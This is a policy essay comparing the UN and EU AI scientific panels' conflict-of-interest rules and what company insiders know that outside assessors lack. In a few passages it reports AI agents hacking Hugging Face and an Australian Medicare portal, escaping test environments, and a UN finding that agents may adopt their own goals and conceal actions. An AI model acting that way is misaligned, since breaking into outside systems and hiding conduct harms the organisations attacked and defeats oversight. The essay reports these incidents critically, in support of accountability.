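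The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* suggests that delegates hardly mentioned company employees. The United States, which voted against the list along with Paraguay, called the whole project an "overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The European Union and the United Kingdom stressed independence in general terms.

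Ukraine, which abstained, made the only complaint about a conflict of interest, and it concerned an expert whom Russia had nominated. Digital Watch does not name the person, but Neznamov is the only Russian on the panel. He works for Sberbank, a state-controlled bank that builds its own AI models, and chairs Russia's National AI Ethics Commission. His job at Sberbank therefore ties him to the Russian government as well as to a company, and the government tie presumably bothered Ukraine more.

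### Is disclosure enough?

The UN has defended its approach only briefly. When Guterres presented the 40 names, he told reporters that members would be "independent of any government, company, or institution" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel's FAQ is slightly more cautious, stating that serving in a personal capacity, with disclosure, "helps to ensure that the Panel's advice remains impartial and independent".

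Guterres's claim that members are independent is true only in the sense that nobody may give them orders. A research director at Meta is not independent of Meta in the ordinary sense. The FAQ's claim is more modest and easier to accept, but it leaves out a necessary step. Disclosure works only if readers can see the forms or someone inside the UN acts on them. The UN has not published the forms or said who acts on them or how.

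A UN official may have promised more than this at the same press event in February. According to Citizen Portal's *UN Secretary‑General submits 40 nominees for independent scientific AI panel* (2026), the official told reporters that the panel would exchange information with private research laboratories in both directions, with safeguards against conflicts of interest. An AI system wrote this summary, so the exact words should not carry much weight. The official reportedly said the safeguards came from the resolution, which contains only those already described.

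The UN can also point out that the panel does not regulate anyone or recommend policies. Bengio told reporters in July that recommendations would make the panel's work "very politicized" and damage its ability to provide evidence. If findings go to diplomats for discussion and nobody can enforce them, a member with a conflict of interest can do less harm than on a body that advises a regulator. That could justify a looser rule than the EU's, but it would not justify keeping the declarations secret.

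As a further protection, the four or six company employees cannot outvote the rest of the panel, which works by consensus anyway. The other co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, said at the July briefing that with 40 scientists who have to agree, "you build toward the center", according to the United Nations transcript. She said the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

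Ressa meant this as reassurance that the report was not alarmist, and on that point it is convincing. It is less reassuring about company influence, since under a consensus rule one determined objector may be enough to weaken a finding, though professors with strong opinions have the same power. Industry does not seem to have toned down the first report. Ressa's three headlines from it were that the pace of AI is accelerating, that power is concentrating in a few companies and countries, and that nobody can guarantee control of the most advanced systems. The members wrote it in about six weeks, which left little time for anyone to win concessions through persistent objections.

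Oweke doubts that the rules achieved what governments wanted. He writes that governments disagreed during the negotiations about how independent the panel should be from them. Developing countries wanted a channel for guiding the panel and more say over nominations, while richer countries "fervently opposed" any such channel. Independence from big technology companies had wide support, but Oweke finds it "questionable" whether the panel can achieve it, because four members work at American firms, some of which face accusations of suppressing their own employees' unfavourable research.

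A tenth of the seats is, on its own, weak evidence of influence. His point about suppression is stronger. If an employer can stop its researchers from publishing bad news, it can probably also discourage them from mentioning it to a UN panel, and a promise to serve in a personal capacity would not release them from a confidentiality agreement. His account may also explain why a widely shared worry about big tech produced such a weak rule. People bargain hardest over what they disagree about, and everyone agreed on this, so perhaps no delegation used its bargaining power to push for a stronger rule.

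Tucker and colleagues, of Umeå University in Sweden, set out what such a clause might contain. They want the UN to publish itemised declarations for every member. Because "disclosure alone is insufficient", they also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, recusal rules, and attention to balance in the teams that write each part. They do not ask for the company members to leave. They think outsiders will keep accusing the panel of industry influence until they can see each member's interests. This is hard to dispute, since nobody outside the panel can currently confirm or rebut such an accusation.

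Tucker and colleagues disagree with Oweke about who should write the panel's rules on conflicts of interest. Oweke expects the panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs to write them, while Tucker and colleagues address their proposal to the member states and the UN secretariat. The secretariat describes its role as support and does not direct the panel's scientific work. The General Assembly could settle the matter when it reviews the panel's terms of reference in 2027, but by then the first members will have served about half of their three-year term.

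The same critics found that the first report gave frontier AI and catastrophic risk much more room than the everyday harms of existing systems. This slant has little to do with company employees, but it matches the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members, whom the critics do not name and whose integrity they do not question. If the critics are right, leading academics did the most to shape the report, and a declaration form would probably not have captured their interests.

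### A panel with rivals on it judges OpenAI

The lack of a recusal rule began to matter in practice in September 2026, when the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*. The brief was about one company's accident. That summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. The brief concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and that stopping this incident did not guarantee control over more capable systems.

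Google DeepMind and Meta compete with OpenAI. Microsoft does too, and is also one of its major investors. So the panel that judged OpenAI included employees of two rivals, who might gain from a harsh verdict, and an employee of a shareholder, who might gain from a mild one. On most scientific committees with a recusal rule, someone would at least have to ask whether Barral, Nickel and Tadesse should step out, but the resolution did not require anyone to raise the question.

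The panel's findings don't seem to favor OpenAI's competitors. Its gravest concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. Bengio said this raised "serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained". Those questions apply to Google and Meta as much as to OpenAI. An employee who wanted to help their company at OpenAI's expense would have preferred a brief about careless security at OpenAI alone. This is some evidence that the company members either judged fairly or had little influence. The evidence would be stronger if the panel had disclosed who wrote the brief and who, if anyone, recused themselves.

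Four days later, Ahmed published his article on the panel's links to people who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, under a headline reporting that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. One quoted word is weak evidence, and it does not show whether the UN promised to do anything about the conflicts. Tucker and colleagues want published declarations, but these would reveal a tie to a donor only if members had to state on the form who funds their research, their institutions and the panel itself.

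## How does the European Union exclude AI providers' staff?

Article 68 of the AI Act requires every member of the EU panel to be able to show "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". In practice, the Commission bars people who currently work for a provider or have a contract with one. Former staff, shareholders and professors with company grants can apply, but they must declare those ties, and Commission officials decide case by case whether the ties matter.

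### Whom the ban covers

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) defines an independent member as one who, throughout the two-year term, is neither employed by a provider nor in a contractual relationship with one "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) extended the ban to the time of application, so applicants could not wait until they were selected to leave a provider. It also left out the condition that the contract could affect independence.

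Without those words, the ban on contracts is so broad that it covers anyone who pays for ChatGPT, since they have a contract with OpenAI. The Commission presumably still applies the regulation's qualifier, but neither text defines how serious a contract must be to fall under the ban. This could matter for former employees who signed confidentiality agreements, which are contracts with a provider and could easily limit what they tell the panel.

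The word "provider" is also broad. The definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu includes public authorities and any "other body" that develops an AI system, so the ban covers a firm that sells software for screening job applicants as well as the developers of the largest models. A university or charity that releases its own model may count too. Non-profit status alone would not exclude Bengio's LawZero from the definition if it offered a system in the EU.

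Neither text sets a waiting period. A researcher could leave a developer on Friday and apply on Monday, and a member could join one the day after their term ends. A member who takes a job at a developer during the term no longer meets the conditions, and the Commission may replace them with someone from its reserve list.

### What candidates have to declare

Every candidate fills in a declaration of interests, and the Commission rejects applications with incomplete forms. Candidates must list any job, consultancy, unpaid post or legal work in the past five years for an organisation with an interest in the panel's field. They must also list votes on such an organisation's decisions or scientific advice, research support, expert testimony, and positions in which they defended an opinion on the subject. They must declare a current investment only if it exceeds €10,000 in one company or carries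 at least 5% of its votes. They must also declare patents, and any interests of a spouse, parent or child that could appear to undermine the candidate's independence.

The question about research support covers the candidate's whole research institution and includes non-financial support. A professor would therefore have to declare computing time donated by a developer, which the UN's rules let her leave out if she sees no conflict. Candidates must also list support from non-profits with an interest in the field, so foundation grants should appear on the form.

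The form has weaknesses. It has no column for amounts, so a candidate with €11,000 in a developer's shares and one with €11 million could give the same answer. Siblings don't count as close family. Candidates also have to judge for themselves which organisations have an interest in the panel's work.

A "yes" on the form does not disqualify anyone. A scientist who left a developer two years ago and kept €50,000 of its shares is no longer an employee, so the ban does not automatically apply to her, but she must declare both the old job and the shares. A professor whose university receives a company grant must declare the grant. If he also advises the company under his own contract, he may be barred, even if his fee is far smaller than the value of the scientist's shares.

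| Candidate | Does the ban apply? | What the candidate declares |
|---|---|---|
| Current employee of a developer | Yes | The job, though declaring it does not help |
| Professor with a personal consultancy contract from a provider | Yes under the call; under the regulation, if the contract could affect independence | The consultancy |
| Professor whose university has a company grant | Not if only the university has the contract | The research support |
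| Former employee with €50,000 in a developer's shares | Not automatically | The shares, and the job if it was within five years |
| Employee of a testing firm that developers pay | Unclear | The job, and any research support |

The EU bans AI providers' employees from the panel and uses something close to recusal for everyone else. When Commission officials find a conflict of interest, they can refuse to appoint the candidate or appoint them with restrictions. They can keep a member out of certain meetings, drafting work, discussions or votes. The panel's secretariat, which the AI Office runs with the Commission's research centre, must also watch for conflicts after members are appointed.

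Members must update their forms whenever their circumstances change, and the AI Office can dismiss those who don't. The Commission publishes the forms while each person is a member, but asks search engines not to list them.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had wanted stricter rules. In its 2024 letter to the Commission, it quoted David Michaels, a former head of the US workplace safety agency, who holds that conflicts of interest cannot be managed and must be eliminated. The council suggested that if the Commission ran short of experts without conflicts, those with conflicts could join the Advisory Forum, a separate body set up under the Act.

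ICCL told the Commission that an impartial panel would not be hard to find, but it also quoted a US antitrust official who found truly neutral academic experts increasingly rare. Both could be true only if European academics are much more neutral than those the official described. The Commission's compromise at least lets readers look up who has taken company money.

### Why an alert about one model raises the stakes

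The EU panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model when it suspects that the model poses a concrete risk at EU level or is powerful enough to fall under the Act's rules on systemic risk. An alert needs a simple majority of members, which means 31 votes on a panel of 60.

The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks. It can close the matter, or demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the company to take measures. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, an alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as having systemic risk, which obliges its provider to assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and meet cybersecurity requirements. A developer's employee who voted on such an alert would help decide whether their employer, or a competitor, had to meet those obligations.

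Access to confidential documents is another reason to exclude employees, even fair-minded ones. The panel member who leads a task, called the rapporteur, can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer if a third of the members support the request. If the AI Office agrees, the rapporteur and up to two colleagues may see the answers, which can contain trade secrets. Developers would not want a competitor's employee to see these answers, because even an honest employee could not forget them.

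ICCL supported its warning about court challenges by citing *D&A Pharma*, a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to authorise a medicine. The European Medicines Agency had consulted an expert who was working on a rival product. An AI developer could make a similar argument against a costly decision that a competitor's scientist had helped to prepare.

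The EU panel is independent of companies but depends on the Commission, which selects its members and assigns most of its tasks. The AI Office helps to run the secretariat, must consent to the rules of procedure and can refuse requests for information. Members can still prepare alerts on their own initiative, which gives them some protection if the regulator is reluctant to act.

### How companies can still take part

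The panel can hear company researchers at thematic hearings. The chair may have the secretariat organise a hearing if at least three members ask for one. The European Commission must publish the list of participants and the hearing's conclusions, but it doesn't have to publish a transcript. If a company scientist explained at a hearing how a safeguard works, outsiders would know that the panel had heard from that company, but not necessarily what the scientist had said.

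Companies choose what to share at hearings, but a formal request for information is binding, and the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one or sends a misleading reply. However, someone who has never worked at a developer may not know that a particular test or log exists, and so may not ask for it.

Companies also have seats on the Advisory Forum, which advises on matters such as technical standards and how to apply the Act. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the forum's members elected two co-chairs at a meeting in November 2026. Catarina Santos Nunes, an executive at the Portuguese AI company Starkdata, represents commercial views, and Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents non-commercial ones. The scientific panel's chair and vice-chair joined the meeting to discuss how the bodies could work together. Companies can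 therefore advise the regulator openly as industry representatives, without their staff voting on alerts.

### Who got the seats

The Commission appointed all 60 members on 1 June 2026. According to the European Commission, most work in academia, and the rest come from organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Ten belong to ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, including Maarten de Rijke of the University of Amsterdam and Mario Fritz of the CISPA research centre in Germany (ELLIS, 2026). The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at the University of Cambridge. Another member, Mantas Mazeika, is from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit (CAIS, 2026).

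The panel is a regional body, and at least four-fifths of its members must be nationals of countries in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Eleven members, one fewer than the maximum, are nationals of other countries, including two Americans, two Britons, two Canadians and one Chinese citizen. The rule is based on nationality rather than workplace, so Alessandro Abate of Oxford counts as Italian and Sahar Abdelnabi, who works in Tübingen, counts as Egyptian.

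The public arguments about membership mostly came before the appointments. Zenner (2025), in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, was more accepting of company ties than ICCL was. Zenner, an adviser to a member of the European Parliament, wrote that the best people in AI often have links to industry through grants, policy work or contracts to test models for weaknesses. He thought this acceptable if enough members had no such links and the panel was impartial as a group. But the call ruled out contracts to test models, at least when the expert signs them personally.

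Zenner worried more about nationality. Governments had insisted on at least one expert from each country where a suitable candidate applied, and he doubted that every small state had someone ready to assess the most advanced models. He wanted fewer generalists and more independent evaluators with first-hand experience of testing such models. The Commission appointed at least one national of each of the 27 member states, but it also appointed several of the specialists Zenner had in mind.

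Some of those specialists are borderline cases under the ban. Marius Hobbhahn and Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research both have seats, although Apollo has tested unreleased models for developers. Either Apollo had no relevant contract when they joined, or the Commission decided that a contract with their employer did not count as a contract with them. The second reading would be lenient towards Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo. Both members' declarations are published.

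The panel also has members who have worked at AI companies. Miles Brundage's former job at OpenAI, for example, falls within the five years that the form covers. People like him can tell colleagues how a developer makes decisions and which records it is likely to keep. But their knowledge goes out of date quickly, and the call was for expertise in subjects that change fast inside companies, such as self-improving AI and the prevention of model theft.

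### The panel's first months

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, October 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. The case raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. Every developer has an interest in the answer, so even a panel member from a company uninvolved in the incidents would not have been neutral.

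The panel contributed questions to the AI Office's formal requests for information, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic about every case in which a model had broken containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed since. If either company's employees had been on the panel, they would have had to recuse themselves or help question their own employer.

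The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November 2026 and was still deciding the scope of its initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control. By then the Commission had announced no alert, opinion or thematic hearing. The panel has published almost nothing, so it is too early to judge whether a panel without company staff makes more mistakes.

### What the EU's rule would do to the UN panel

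Under the EU's rule, the UN panel would almost certainly lose the six members with posts at Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce, Sberbank and Multiverse Computing. A second job at a university would not exempt anyone. For academics who co-founded smaller firms, the outcome would depend on whether they still had a job or contract there and whether the firm counted as a provider. The ban on employees and contractors would not cover a founder who had kept only shares, but officials could still refuse the appointment for lack of independence.

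The ban might also be harder to apply worldwide. ICCL expected the Commission to find impartial experts easily because the EU and its member states fund so many good academics. The UN has to recruit from countries with far less public money for AI research, where companies may employ some of the few people with the right experience.

The EU's declaration form would affect more people than its ban. The other 34 members of the UN panel would have to publish their recent jobs, research funding and larger shareholdings. Outsiders could then check whether a professor on the panel depends on a developer's money.

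## What do company researchers know that outsiders do not?

Company researchers know how their employer trains its models, what its unreleased models can do and what problems it has not made public. Published papers contain little of this. But companies forbid their staff to reveal most of it, so a panel that includes an employee may still not get the information.

### Where the models and researchers are

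According to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), universities built only one of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 without a company's involvement. OpenAI and Alibaba together released 30 of these models, and neither company has a known current employee on the UN panel.

Academics still write most AI papers, producing 68% of publications in 2024 compared with industry's 11.5%. Industry accounted for 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 but only six in 2024, perhaps partly because companies now publish less of their best work. An assessment that summarizes the literature can therefore find most of its writers at universities.

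An assessment that excludes company researchers would have a harder time finding people who have trained a frontier model. Direct counts of these people are hard to find, but the jobs new graduates take give some idea of where they work. In the US and Canada, about 63% of new AI PhDs in 2024 went into industry, 32% into academia and under 5% into government, according to Stanford HAI.

Developers have also become less open, at least by one measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to just over 40. Companies disclosed the least about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release. On the 34 questions about what goes into building a model, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored at most three points each.

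Part of the drop comes from a harder test, which kept only nine of the earlier questions. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. Only seven companies submitted reports, down from 14 the year before. A role in an assessment evidently doesn't commit a company to openness, since Microsoft and Cohere declined to take part although both review the Safety Report and Microsoft has an employee on the UN panel.

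### Six kinds of private knowledge

Some of these secrets come out within months, and others may never do so. The periods in this table are rough because outsiders can only learn how long a company kept a secret after it comes out.

| Kind of knowledge | How long it stays private | Where else an assessor could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Usually months, but longer if the company never releases the model | Testers with early access |
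| Training methods and compute | Years, or permanently | Outside estimates, or a regulator's demand for documents |
| Internal test results | Until release for the results a company selects, often permanently for the rest | Repeating the tests on the released model |
| Incidents | Weeks or months if the company reports them, otherwise indefinitely | The victim, or mandatory reports |
| How safeguards perform in use | Mostly permanently | Attacks on the public product, which give part of the answer |
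| Skill in judging results | Indefinitely, because people learn it by doing the work | Former staff, and outsiders who work closely with similar models |

The best reason to worry about a panel of outsiders is that companies have models they haven't released. According to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic published charts of its models' progress in December 2026 that included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the best model then available to the public. Anyone who assessed the frontier that month using only released models would have underestimated it.

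Outsiders can more easily make up for not seeing internal test results, because they can often run similar tests once the model is on sale. But they won't know which tests the company ran and didn't report. Nor can they tell whether the test answers were in the training data, since Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed this overlap. Published safety results are particularly patchy. AI News reports that most entries in Stanford's comparison of frontier models on safety and responsibility tests are empty. Developers do run such tests, but they seldom publish the results in a form that allows comparison between companies.

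Outsiders can test a company's safeguards by measuring how often their own attacks succeed, but an assessor who relies on these tests won't know how often the safeguards fail in real use. Only the company can see how many real users get past a filter, how many harmless requests it blocks, and what staff do about either problem.

The same December charts give an example of the skill needed to judge results. They plot pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before the company trains it further to solve problems and act as an assistant. A lower loss is better, but a newcomer might not know that a model with a higher loss can be more capable. According to Anthropic's figures, reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on an index of capabilities, while OpenAI's o3 had a worse loss of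 about 0.90 but scored 149. Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, had improved o3 while leaving its loss almost unchanged.

People who train models would quickly spot that trap, and so would some outsiders. The independent evaluator METR lacked the data it needed until OpenAI published its own loss curve in November. METR then estimated that the loss had been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in 2022–2025, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). METR also noticed that capabilities had not sped up to match, and researchers still disagree about why.

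### Would an insider have corrected the compute estimates?

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Lawmakers use it to decide whom to regulate. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, and the EU presumes that a general-purpose model above 10^25 poses systemic risk. Most leading developers don't publish the number, so outsiders have to estimate it.

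Stanford HAI describes how Epoch AI estimates the compute used to train a model. Epoch works from the hardware and how the developer used it, or from the model's design and the amount of training data. If it can do neither, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. This last method overestimates compute when a company has learned to train more efficiently, because the company's model scores as well as one trained with more compute.

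Outsiders overestimated how much compute was used to train Claude models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), released the company's loss curve and remarked that developers rarely share such data. According to Faisal, Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with under 10^26 operations, far below outside estimates. Stanford HAI had been too optimistic in describing training compute as something outsiders could estimate independently, even as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google withheld the size of their models and datasets.

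One outsider showed where his own estimate had probably gone wrong. In a forum thread started by backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, Vladimir Nesov explained that he had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 operations. The usual rule of thumb is

compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

where active parameters are the numbers inside the model that it uses for any one piece of text, and tokens are the pieces. Nesov had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 tokens for each, or 78 trillion tokens, which gives roughly 3 × 10^26. He now guesses 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens for each. That makes 27 trillion tokens and about 7 × 10^25 operations, a quarter of the first figure.

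Neither set of inputs is public. Nesov estimated the model's size partly from what Anthropic would need to earn on each query. Two reasonable guesses, each too high by a factor of two or less, were enough to put the model on the wrong side of California's threshold.

An Anthropic employee with access to the training records could have seen the mistake at once. But the UN panel has no Anthropic employee, and its members from Google DeepMind and Meta would not have known. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish has said that even Anthropic can't see other developers' training data. A panel that wanted this kind of correction for every developer would need an employee from each.

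An Anthropic scientist on the panel might still not have corrected the estimates. McCandlish said that the leading developers keep their compute figures secret for competitive reasons, and that publishing Anthropic's had a downside. Until 4 December, the scientist would have needed the company's permission to give the number. They could usefully have advised colleagues not to rely on the estimates, but colleagues could not have checked the advice. A careful employer might object even to that, since hinting that an estimate is too high reveals something about the secret figure.

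Anthropic's leaders decided to publish the figure less than two weeks after OpenAI's chief scientist published similar data. Everyone learned it on the same day, whether or not their panel had company members. The figure is also incomplete. Nesov pointed out that it describes only "most" of the models, so the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10^26. An assessor would want to know which models, if any, exceeded that amount, because this affects whether governments could limit dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters. backslashN thought the news was very bad for such plans, while Nesov thought the effect depended on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need.

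### Would an insider have revealed the Medicare breach?

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that was researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

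The prime minister's office learned of the breach 92 days after it happened. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed it for up to 54 of those days. The company's security team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs, and had documented it by 12 August. OpenAI took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The news then took nine days to pass through the Australian government to the prime minister's office.

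A panel member from the company could not have helped in the first period, because there was no information yet to pass on. The UN panel's first report, published by July, would have missed the breach even if OpenAI employees had been on the panel.

In the second period, the security team and presumably management knew. A research scientist with a seat on an international panel might well have heard nothing. One who had heard would still have faced OpenAI's own plan for disclosure. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the company says it wanted to finish investigating before giving the agencies a detailed account, and that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The same site relays a Guardian report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's acting prime minister in September and did not mention the breach. It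 seems very unlikely that an employee would have raised it in a drafting meeting when Altman had not raised it with the government concerned.

In the third period, the problem was that OpenAI wrote to an inbox for public tip-offs, which staff checked once a day. Even Australia's own AI Safety Institute took nine days to hear. An agreed emergency contact would have fixed this, but a scientific panel would have been an unlikely way to get one.

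An insider could have been more useful before the breach. Somebody who had run such agents would have known that developers sometimes gave them internet access without the usual safeguards, and that the logs were too large for anyone to read as they came in. They could have told a panel to ask who checks those logs, and how soon. An employee may be able to share more about general working practices like these than about the details of an incident. Outsiders could have asked the same question, but they had less reason to think of it.

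### What employees are free to say

Employees of AI companies normally sign contracts that forbid them to disclose confidential information during or after their employment. The company can waive this restriction, but then the panel learns only what the company is willing to release, which it could have provided in writing.

Trade-secret law adds a second barrier. Training methods and unpublished test results can count as trade secrets if they are valuable and the company takes care to keep them private. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. It does not protect disclosures to a UN panel or to a professor who chairs an international report.

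Whistleblower laws go further, though they too were not written for scientific panels, and employees can use them without sitting on one. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Frontier developers cannot use contracts to stop them from reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to public safety that arises from a catastrophic risk. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or people inside the company with the power to act. The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and employees can report these to the authorities.

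These laws would have done little to correct the compute estimates. Anthropic broke no law by training its models with less compute than outsiders assumed, and an efficient training run is not in itself a danger that an employee could report. Much of what an assessment needs is ordinary information like this, which would correct a paragraph without embarrassing anyone. Whistleblower protection covers reports of wrongdoing and serious danger, so an employee who wants to correct a harmless mistake can have less legal protection than one who wants to expose a scandal.

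Within these limits, a company researcher can still explain how a method works in general, point to published results that colleagues have missed, or say that a claim sounds wrong. Readers and colleagues can't see the grounds for such a judgement, so they have to decide how far to trust it and whether the researcher's employment has shaped it.

### Other ways to get the information

The easiest substitute is to ask companies directly and show them the draft. Wan and colleagues sent each of the 13 companies its provisional scores. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on about 19 of the 100 questions, and scores rose by almost ten points. Companies had a reason to push their scores up, but Wan and colleagues decided which changes to accept. The Safety Report uses company reviewers in a similar way. These results suggest that such a review can catch many omissions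 without giving companies control over the text.

Some of what assessors miss is public. For the six companies that had not submitted reports, Wan and colleagues searched public documents by hand and had an AI agent search them too. The agent added information on about 13 questions per company but missed things people had found on about eight. People still had to check its findings, and it added almost nothing on how companies had built their models, which is the information they really keep secret.

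Former employees can supply much of the skill needed to judge results, but not recent facts. Somebody who left Anthropic in July 2026 would have missed all three unreleased models on its charts. Former employees also remain bound by confidentiality. In 2024, OpenAI released most of its former staff from promises not to disparage the company, but not from their duty to keep its secrets.

Mandatory reporting is the best way to learn about incidents, because it doesn't depend on anyone's willingness to talk. Under California's SB 53, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days of discovering it. If a similar deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 27 August, two weeks before it did. But SB 53 itself would probably not have covered the breach, because its definition of a critical safety incident mostly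 requires death or injury. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California's government rather than Australia's.

Such rules can also depend on facts that only the company has. According to IT之家, McCandlish said that the Hugging Face break-in had escaped regulation because the rules relied only on a compute threshold of 10^26. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. If developers keep their compute secret, outsiders can't easily tell which models a reporting law covers, let alone which reports are missing.

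Government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release under agreements with developers. This gives them a view of unreleased models that no academic has, and lets them compare several developers, which an employee of one company can't do. But testers see only the model that the company hands over, usually for a limited time, and may not see how the company trained it or what happened in its other tests. They also have to protect what they learn in confidence. Although the UK institute hosts part of the Safety Report's secretariat, its testers presumably can't share a developer's secrets with the report's writers.

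Outside researchers with access to a company's internal systems could provide more of what an employee knows than any other substitute could. Anthropic announced plans in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* to bring in evaluators from several independent organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, track key measurements and report incidents. Evaluators with that access could have seen the compute figures, and at OpenAI they might have asked in June who was reading the agents' logs.

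The plan covers only Anthropic, which can choose its evaluators and could presumably dismiss them. For an international assessment, the terms on which the evaluators may publish matter as much as their access. If Anthropic has to approve what they release, they will be in much the same position as its employees. If they can publish their findings or brief a panel in confidence, the panel could learn a great deal about what happens inside a developer without including any of its staff.

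## Does working for a company change a scientist's judgement?

Working for a company probably does change a scientist's judgement, but nobody seems to have measured the effect on an AI panel. The best figures come from American drug committees, where scientists with financial ties only to a drug's maker were moderately more likely to vote for the drug. A study of medical grants complicates the case for exclusion, because it found that biased reviewers can still improve a committee's decisions.

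### Four routes from a job to a judgement

Self-interest is the most obvious way that working for a company could change a scientist's judgement. A scientist at a developer may lose a promotion, or lose money on their shares, if governments decide that the company's models are dangerous. Even an honest scientist may therefore look harder for flaws in a study that hurts the company than in one that favours it.

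It isn't always clear which conclusion a developer would prefer. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI is not significantly speeding up AI research from end to end. That finding makes the technology look less risky, which suits a company that fears regulation, but the opposite finding might impress investors.

A shared outlook can affect scientists' judgement even when money doesn't. People who work at the same laboratory for years argue with the same colleagues and come to agree on which problems are serious. A safety researcher at a developer may assume that someone will build more powerful models, and so study only how to make them safer. They might hold that view just as firmly after leaving the company.

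Employers also control what their scientists publish. This may leave the scientist's own opinion untouched, but it changes the evidence that everyone else reads.

The last route is selection, which happens before the job begins. Someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models is unlikely to apply to a developer, and the developer is unlikely to hire them. The company may then encourage only some of its staff to apply for a seat on a panel.

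| Route | What it affects | Would it stop if the scientist left the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | How the scientist weighs evidence about the company | Mostly, if they also sold their shares |
| Shared outlook | Which questions and methods seem reasonable to them | Slowly, if at all |
| Employer control | What they may publish or say | Partly, because confidentiality agreements continue |
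| Selection | Who becomes a company researcher or a candidate | No, because the opinions came before the job |

Most studies cannot separate these four routes. If company scientists were more optimistic about safety than professors, any of them could be the reason. The reason matters for membership rules, because a ban on current employees, like the EU's, excludes the person whose salary is at stake but may admit a former colleague with the same outlook.

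### Industry ties in AI and social media research

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that the share of AI papers funded by industry rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020. These papers were more likely than papers without such funding to cite other industry-funded papers, and they favoured recent work.

Industry papers' tendency to cite recent work from other companies could reflect a shared outlook among industry researchers. It could also arise because companies work mainly on large models, where most of the relevant papers are recent and come from other companies. Insularity doesn't make a paper's conclusions wrong. For an assessment, it may matter more that industry-funded papers attract more citations. An assessor who starts with the best-known papers will read a lot of company-funded work, even on a panel without company staff.

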